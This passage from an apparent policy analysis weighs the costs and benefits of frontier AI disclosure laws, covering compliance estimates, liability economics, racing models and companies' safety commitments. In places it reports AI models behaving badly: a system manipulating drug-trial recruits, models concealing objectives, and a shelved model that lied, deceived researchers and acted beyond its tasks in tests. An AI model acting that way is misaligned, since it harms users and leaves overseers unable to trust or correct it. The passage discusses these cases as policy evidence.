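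Papers have continued to cite the figures since they were corrected. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applied the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models" and the 17 percent to affected AI efforts in general. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) stated that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the total expense of an AI system. Both papers presented the figures as maximums but left out the assumption that the company had met none of the requirements beforehand. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives different figures, of €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. These are also for a small company, with 50 workers in this case, that has a high-risk product.

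Applying the 17 percent to a frontier model would produce an absurd result. The Future Society's figure for a model at 10^26 operations is nearly €2 billion, and 17 percent of that is about €339 million, some 240 times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost. The two studies share one input, the €330,000 for a quality management system, which The Future Society took from the same European impact assessment work. A fixed cost of that size is a serious problem for a company with 50 workers but barely noticeable for one that can train a frontier model.

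### How accurate such forecasts have been

Official estimates of compliance burden have a poor record, with errors in both directions. GAO examined 200 federal information requests in 2018, the 50 largest from each of four agencies. In 76 of them, the agency had not converted the hours into dollars, but the White House budget office had approved all 76. One request underestimated costs by as much as $270 million, while another overestimated the time by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often omitted benefits such as insurance and pensions, which can add a third to the wage bill.

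Small assumptions had large effects on the estimates. The Food and Drug Administration estimated that a pharmacist needed five seconds to hand a patient a medication guide. A distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first, and the agency raised the figure to three minutes, 36 times as long. The comment worked because it described a specific task the agency had missed. The trade groups came close to this in their comments on the Commerce rule, where they listed the teams involved but did not say how long any team would need.

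Larger disclosure laws allow a comparison between forecast and actual costs. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and, at larger companies, an outside auditor to check the assessment. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forecast an average cost of about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fees. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, 217 companies reported an average cost of $4.36 million for the first year.

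The comparison overstates the SEC's error, because the surveyed companies were much larger than average and their figure included the cost of auditors. Even so, the SEC's forecast was far too low, because auditors and managers read the requirement cautiously and tested far more controls than the SEC expected. Costs fell later, partly because regulators told auditors in 2007 to focus on the most important risks.

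The SEC's forecast for conflict minerals, by contrast, was too high. Under a 2012 rule, companies must investigate whether certain metals in their products come from mines that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC predicted an initial cost of $3 billion to $4 billion, and the National Association of Manufacturers predicted $9 billion to $16 billion. After the first reports in 2014, researchers at Tulane University estimated that companies had spent about $709 million. The gap is partly because the SEC expected the rule to affect about 6,000 companies and only about 1,300 filed. The totals may also cover somewhat different costs, since suppliers do much of the investigating.

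Frontier AI laws are unlikely to repeat the conflict minerals mistake, because everyone knows roughly which companies they cover. The Sarbanes-Oxley mistake is a greater danger, particularly once the Illinois audits begin, because an auditor who fears blame for missing something has a strong reason to ask for more documents. This is less likely under California's law, which has no auditor. If the highest first-year figure in the table were too low by a factor of about 48, as the SEC's forecast was, the cost would be $53 million, more than a tenth of the threshold revenue. Nothing suggests an error of that size for SB 53, but the calculation shows why a low forecast alone should not settle the argument.

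### The records that would settle it

None of these estimates uses a frontier developer's own accounts. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so the large developers could now work out most of what compliance costs them from their payrolls and invoices. The most useful record would show the hours that lawyers, managers and safety researchers each spent on each document, and the payments to outside lawyers and evaluators. It would also separate the first year from later ones, since writing a framework takes more work than revising it.

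Those records would give the total cost. To find the added cost, someone would also need to know what each company did in 2025 and what it had planned to do next. System cards and frameworks from before the law provide part of that baseline, and internal budgets could provide more. Companies just above the $500 million threshold would be especially useful to study, because they have the least revenue to spread the cost over and are less likely to have already had a full safety program.

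Measuring delays requires different evidence. A developer could record the dates when a model was otherwise ready for release and when its transparency report was finished. If the report was rarely the last thing finished, it would account for little of the delay, which is the most expensive item on the opponents' list.

Companies have little reason to volunteer all this, and one that wants weaker rules could exaggerate its costs. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, so it could ask every large developer the same questions and publish only averages. The Internal Revenue Service similarly surveys a sample of taxpayers each year about the time and money they spend on their returns. Because there are so few frontier developers, the New York office would have to take care that an average of five or six companies did not reveal what any one of them had spent. The office's bills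 to developers will show the cost of supervision from 2027, and the first audit invoices in Illinois should follow a year later.

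## How much of a catastrophic loss a developer would bear

Even a cheap reporting duty would be wasteful if developers already took every precaution worth taking. Whether they do depends partly on how much of the loss from a disaster would fall on them and how much would be external harm, meaning loss to people other than the developer, its owners and its customers. Economists compare the developer's share with the external harm using expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

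Suppose that Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, is worth $100 billion, and that one of its models could cause a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $1 trillion of damage to other people. A $300 million precaution would lower the probability of that disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. This would reduce Tamarack's own expected loss by $100 million and everyone else's by $1 billion. Society would get back more than three times what the precaution costs, but a company that cared only about its owners' money would decline it, because they would be spending $300 million to save $100 million.

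Tamarack's decision changes at a value of $300 billion, because 0.1 percent of that equals the cost of the precaution. The calculation leaves out external harm, so Tamarack would have no more reason to prevent the same disaster if it did $10 trillion of damage.

### What today's valuations change

The leading developers are worth far more than $300 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI's latest funding round, which was still incomplete in early December, reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

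At Anthropic's valuation, the precaution would save the owners an expected $1.75 billion, nearly six times its cost. Anthropic would pay for it even if it were purely selfish, so the incentive argument holds for this disaster.

That result assumes that the disaster would destroy the company. If a criminal had used the model and the public mostly blamed the criminal, shareholders might lose much less. The precaution would pay for itself only if Anthropic's owners expected the disaster to cost them at least 17 percent of the company's value. The threshold is 24 percent for OpenAI and 8 percent for Microsoft, though a disaster would probably cost Microsoft a smaller share of its value because it sells so much besides AI.

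Even a highly valued developer can have too little incentive to prevent larger disasters. Suppose the precaution costs $3 billion and the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. The same 0.1-point reduction in risk now saves other people an expected $10 billion, but it still saves Anthropic only $1.75 billion, so Anthropic would decline the precaution if it considered only its own interests.

A high valuation adds even less incentive for caution when the precaution is delay, because the cost of delay tends to grow with the company's value. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a developer 1 percent of its value in lost customers. Even if a disaster would destroy the company, the developer gains from waiting only if the tests lower the probability of disaster by more than one percentage point, whether it is worth $100 billion or $2 trillion. Anthropic told investors in its October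 2026 share prospectus that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

In a smaller incident, a company can lose more than the victims do. If an accident did $1 billion of damage and took 2 percent off Anthropic's value, shareholders would lose $35 billion. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving models as this kind of operational risk, which could hurt investors through lawsuits and tighter regulation.

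Reputational losses are hard to measure, though. Two months after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI was still asking investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to $1.25 trillion when investor interest fell short (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026), but many things besides the hack could explain the shortfall.

Concern for its reputation leads a company to prevent catastrophes only when the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. Better containment of models during testing plausibly prevents both, but a filter against embarrassing answers does little to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

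### Injurers who cannot pay

A court can order a developer to pay for the damage it caused, but cannot collect more than the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects parties that are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no additional reason to prevent it.

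In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the injurer minimizes x + p(x)h. But a risk-neutral injurer with assets y smaller than h minimizes x + p(x)y, and therefore takes too little care. If its assets are small enough, it takes none. It may also enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

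Much depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Suppose damages are the only way Tamarack could lose its $100 billion. Under strict liability, the $300 million precaution is still worth only $100 million to it. Under negligence, if a court would count the precaution as reasonable care, Tamarack faces an expected loss of $1 billion without it and owes nothing with it, so it would pay the $300 million. Shavell proved that a negligence rule can produce the right level of care in companies with too few assets for strict liability to do so.

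To apply this rule, a court must know what reasonable care is. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that victims must prove that a developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Frontier AI has few such precautions. Published frameworks could help establish some, because a victim could point to a test that every other developer runs.

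Even a victim who won a lawsuit might collect little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The $131 billion would cover 13 percent of a trillion-dollar loss, and suppliers might claim some of it. The company's market value would not help the victims, because it mostly reflects expected future profits, which the disaster would have ended.

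Insurance could cover some of the gap, but a company that can't pay in full has little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. If a government made insurance compulsory, developers would pay for expected harm in advance. Shavell found that this improves care only if insurers can observe how careful a company is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company may be less careful than one with its own assets at stake. A disclosure law would give insurers some of the information they need. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

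Shavell's other remedies also have limits:

- **Minimum assets.** A state could admit only companies rich enough to pay for the worst case, but this would exclude some that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to do.
- **Wider liability.** Courts could make parent companies or shareholders pay. This reduces risk only if they have money of their own at stake and some control over the developer.
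- **Criminal penalties.** Prison can deter people whose assets are too small for damages to matter, but imprisoning people is costly for society.
- **Safety regulation.** A rule works whether or not the company could pay, but a regulator that understands the risk poorly will write poor rules.

### Stronger liability as an alternative to reporting

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for all the harm they cause, whether they would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

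For frontier AI, liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of precautions to developers, who know far more than officials. But a developer might be unable to pay for the harm, and victims might be unable to prove which model helped a criminal. Both problems favor regulation. Liability is probably cheaper to run, since courts act only after someone is hurt, but regulation need not cost much either, because there are so few developers to watch.

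*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally best. A transparency mandate would make both work better by giving officials and courts some of the information developers have, without requiring officials to choose the precautions.

Weil wants to rely mainly on liability. He would have courts treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity that carries strict liability, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Because bankruptcy limits what any company can pay after a catastrophe, he would also allow punitive damages, beyond compensation, after near misses.

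His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by manipulating them, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The drug company didn't want the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same fault might have hidden it until it could do much more harm. A court would therefore make those responsible pay damages for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

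The plan works only if near misses are common enough. Weil calculates that if 1,000 occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. By the same arithmetic, if a court could collect at most $100 billion from Tamarack, accounting for a $1 trillion harm would take ten near misses per catastrophe, and a $10 trillion harm would take a hundred. Nobody knows the ratio, and it could be low for models that conceal their faults.

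Weil admits that liability has other gaps. It gives a company little reason to pay for safety research that also benefits its rivals. Victims can't easily sue a developer for publishing techniques that cause another company to rush. Courts may also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few local assets.

A court can punish a near miss with damages only if someone finds out about it, and large damages would give a company more reason to keep it secret. SB 53's reporting requirement would help only a little, because most of its incident categories require an injury and the reports are confidential.

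### Why rivals may cut safety together

The calculations so far have considered each developer in isolation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a disaster would harm everyone and nobody wants one.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

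Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and every team chooses complete safety when μ is at least en.

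Disaster is therefore less likely when there are few teams, when they don't much mind losing to each other, and when ability counts for much more than cutting corners. This table uses the formulas with μ set to 2, which means the largest possible lead in ability is worth twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution. The percentages are probabilities of disaster that illustrate how the model works, not forecasts.

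| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The model also implies that disaster becomes more likely when teams learn about abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This is an argument for keeping the abilities of unreleased AI models confidential, as SB 53 largely does with summaries of internal use. It is a much weaker argument against publishing safety practices, because the teams in the model cannot make binding promises about safety or respond to each other's promises. In practice the two kinds of information overlap, since a published risk assessment can reveal how capable an AI model is.

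The model also greatly simplifies the industry by assuming one race with one winner. In practice, developers release new AI models every few months, and several developers make money. Still, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals unless its AI models sped up their own improvement. A company that believes this will expect to lose a lot from any delay.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat safety as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Every company would be better off if all were careful, but each has a reason to cut corners. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better by copying the leader. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider a worst case.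 Drug companies also gain from speed, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize them for safety failures.

A numerical example shows when being careful is rational in their framework. Suppose two developers each get 10 if both are careful and 5 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 12 and its careful rival gets 2. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so even a developer that fully trusts its rival to be careful has reason to cut corners. Now suppose fines or angry customers reduce the 12 to 8. Being careful becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to be careful. If a careful developer with a careless rival gets 4 instead of 2, this threshold falls to 33 percent.

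Askell and colleagues argue that companies build trust by being open about what they do and intend. A disclosure law can therefore help in the second and third versions of the example, where each developer would be careful if it trusted the other. It helps in the first version only if publicity also makes cutting corners less profitable. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly are more likely to cooperate, because each can reward or punish the other's past conduct.

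### Why silence can give a company away

The economics of disclosure offers some support for the claim that a mandate adds nothing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both made the argument in 1981.

Suppose four developers sell similar models, and each knows how safe its own model is. If customers knew too, they would pay $90 million, $70 million, $50 million and $30 million for a year's use. If every developer stays silent, customers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, $60 million. The developers of the two safest models would earn more by proving how safe they are, so they do. Customers then know that a silent developer has one of the other two models, and offer the average of those, $40 million. The developer of the $50 million model now gains by proving its safety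 as well. Only the developer of the least safe model is still silent, and customers, who can tell which model it has, pay $30 million.

Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked perfectly, customers would learn everything without a law. For that to happen, disclosure must be free, and customers must be able to check claims, know the company has the information, and care about it. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of these conditions.

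Suppose that publishing costs each developer $15 million. The two safest still publish, but the $50 million developer would keep only $35 million if it did, so it stays silent and gets $40 million. If publishing costs $25 million, only the safest developer publishes. Available estimates suggest that writing the documents costs a frontier developer much less than this. The larger costs come from what plaintiffs, competitors and attackers could do with the contents. A mandate solves this part of the problem because companies must publish even when staying silent would leave them better off, although redactions bring some of the problem back.

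**Outsiders can't check safety claims.** If the least safe developer can claim to be the safest without being caught, customers will ignore all such claims and pay every developer a price based on average safety. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI with aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate. Even experts could miss the hidden objectives that worry Seth and Sankarapu. SB 53's ban on misleading statements makes lying riskier, but requiring disclosure doesn't by itself let outsiders check a claim.

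**Outsiders don't know whether a silent developer has tested its model.** If four more developers have never tested their models, and those models are worth $60 million on average, the two safest of the original four still publish their results. But the $50 million developer can now stay silent, because customers will pay an average of about $53 million for a model from a silent developer. A frontier AI developer can plausibly claim not to know how safe its model is. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

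A law that requires developers to disclose only their test results can give them another reason not to test. The EU's requirement to run tests therefore addresses this problem better than SB 53's requirement to describe them, though neither can make a company report a danger its tests miss.

**The people at risk aren't the customers.** Suppose the four models differ mainly in how much they endanger people other than their customers, and customers care only a tenth as much about that risk as about their own safety. The amounts that depend on safety shrink to $9 million, $7 million, $5 million and $3 million. If publishing costs $4 million, even the safest developer won't publish, because it would keep only $5 million, less than the $6 million average it would get by staying silent.

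How badly this condition fails depends on the danger. Askell and colleagues discuss a Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could hurt pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Drivers who insisted on good brakes for their own safety would have protected pedestrians too. An AI agent that breaks into computer systems is somewhat similar. It might attack its own user, so customers have a reason to ask about that risk, but they have no such reason to ask whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

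Investors care about a developer's losses, and securities law requires companies to tell them a lot about the risks. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages on risks to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes it for containing little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover those. SB 53 is a modest version of that idea. It lets people who will never buy a model read about its dangers, but they can't put pressure on the developer by withholding payment, so they have to work through journalists, voters and officials.

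### What publicity would have to cost Tamarack

A disclosure law doesn't increase what a court could collect from Tamarack or reduce what the company gains by releasing a model first. If Tamarack is worth $100 billion, taking the $300 million precaution still saves it only $100 million. The law can change Tamarack's decision only by making it more expensive to refuse the precaution.

Tamarack would do better to take the precaution if it would lose more than $200 million in business, staff or goodwill once people learned it had refused. That is only 0.2 percent of its value, and it could lose that much if a few large customers left. SB 53's fines are far below that amount.

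But SB 53 doesn't make a developer list the safeguards it considered and rejected, so readers would have to notice for themselves that something was missing from Tamarack's framework.

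## Whether voluntary promises have been kept

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about catastrophic risk. Their record before then is the best available evidence of what companies do without a disclosure law. But legislators were already drafting bills, which gave companies hoping to head off regulation a reason to behave well. They would lose that reason if the threat of regulation went away.

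Some of the promises were about being careful and others about telling the public, and companies did not keep both kinds equally well.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

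In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

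The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September.

Companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on helping people identify AI-generated audio and images. That average is inflated because companies that make no such models got full marks; the eight that do averaged 84 percent. Companies scored lowest, at 17 percent, on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note is "clearly incentivized by market forces".

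A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well without saying so publicly, and some signatories barely develop models of their own. The low score for protecting weights is therefore evidence of a weak incentive to disclose, but very limited evidence of how safe the weights were. The need for security only partly excuses the silence at best, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something about their precautions.

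High scores are hard to interpret too. The commitments included promises such as "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't account for what the companies would have done without signing, so even OpenAI's 83 percent doesn't show that the commitments changed its behavior.

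### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft and fifteen other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it what level of risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Several more companies signed later.

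It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve signatories that had published one and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A third of these companies therefore broke the plainest promise they had made. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

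Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI then graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

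Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Eight of the companies also appear in the White House study:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (framework: Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
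| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is similar in both columns, but the levels aren't comparable. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, so an 18 percent score doesn't mean a company kept 18 percent of its promises. They graded only the text of each framework, and a company's practice could be better or worse. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

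Rivals' existing commitments are a more useful benchmark. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best passages together would earn 75 percent, compared with 20 percent for the median company. Seven of the twelve frameworks earned nothing for internal audit. Nearly all scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept.

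Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. For example, if a company's framework allows it to pause development "where appropriate", almost any decision complies. Twelve companies published frameworks without a legal duty to do so, which shows that they had some incentive to disclose. But the contents suggest that this incentive was too weak to get most of them to make commitments that outsiders could hold them to.

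### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The California report used the 2024 edition as evidence that developers could disclose more. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare all three editions:

| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Top score |
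|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies themselves | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. Companies prepared their own reports that year and, on average, used them to release previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. This was still real disclosure, and companies made it because they were asked to and their answers would be ranked.

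The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were entirely new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter, so a company could have lost points without disclosing any less. The researchers also added Chinese companies, so the 2025 scores cover a different group of companies.

Other details suggest that some companies did become less open. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost only 2 to 6 points on the same harder test. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to prepare a report fell from 14 to 7, although the researchers approached more companies than before. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 that year, was among those that stopped preparing one. One company that declined said its staff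 were too busy.

The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, reputation gives them a reason to disclose as much as their peers do, but not more.

The Index is a poor guide to safety, however. Much of it covers training data, energy use and customers, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are the safest. The Index also isn't fully independent of the argument for disclosure laws, because Rishi Bommasani, first author of the California report, helped produce both the Index and the White House scores.

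### Late reports and looser frameworks

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the initial release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations are plausible, but each company could decide for itself what counted as "experimental" or "frontier".

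xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share test results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, as TechCrunch reported. If so, xAI had enough incentive to run the tests and too little to publish them on time. The card appeared in August.

Several companies also loosened their frameworks before any American law held them to the text:

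- **OpenAI** added a clause in April 2025 that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its reasoning was that such a release could change the overall level of risk. It promised to announce any adjustment and to make one only if this didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.
- **Anthropic** narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned this because Anthropic had not said how many employees had such access.
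- **xAI** put specific capability thresholds in its draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

OpenAI's clause is the most relevant to the argument about incentives because it openly makes one company's precautions depend on another's. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards. Companies have good reasons to revise their plans as they learn more about their models, but when they publish no list of changes and no justification, outsiders can't tell whether a revision reflects new knowledge or a retreat from the original commitment.

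These episodes are strong evidence against the claim that incentives to disclose are enough, since even the leading companies published late, or chose not to publish, when they had a model to release. None of the episodes led to a known disaster, so they don't show that the companies were reckless.

### OpenAI shelves a model

Two decisions in 2026 are better evidence for the other side. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

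*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes more detailed reporting by The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. It was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, a feature customers pay for.

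OpenAI therefore gave something up with this decision, which shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished product. The loss was limited because OpenAI had other new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

An agent that lies to its user and opens applications without permission is also a bad product, and OpenAI's customers would have been among the first people it harmed, so the case is weaker evidence about dangers that affect only people who don't use the product.

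The decision was also not wholly voluntary, since SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its own framework. No law required OpenAI to explain publicly why a model it never released had failed, but it confirmed the main reason anyway. A newspaper reported the details.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

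*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. It had already begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei describes this work as a voluntary and unilateral commitment.

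In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and says this is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does most of the progress that leads to dangerous capabilities.

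The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI increasingly automated its own development, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

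These estimates measure how much time the world gains, not what Anthropic gives up. A company could lose an important lead over its rivals while barely changing the date at which somebody builds a dangerous model. The estimates also leave out the stated purpose of the delay. If the delay makes the next model's weights harder to steal, the two or three days gained don't measure that benefit.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rise also makes the delay look less like a sacrifice. Anthropic had completed the largest share offering on record eleven days earlier, and a reputation for care may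 benefit it more than six weeks of pretraining.

Whatever the motive, the developer took a precaution before anything went wrong and then announced it. This supports the claims about both safety and disclosure, but only for one company at one moment. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), who has followed Anthropic closely, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

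### An understated report and three dismissals

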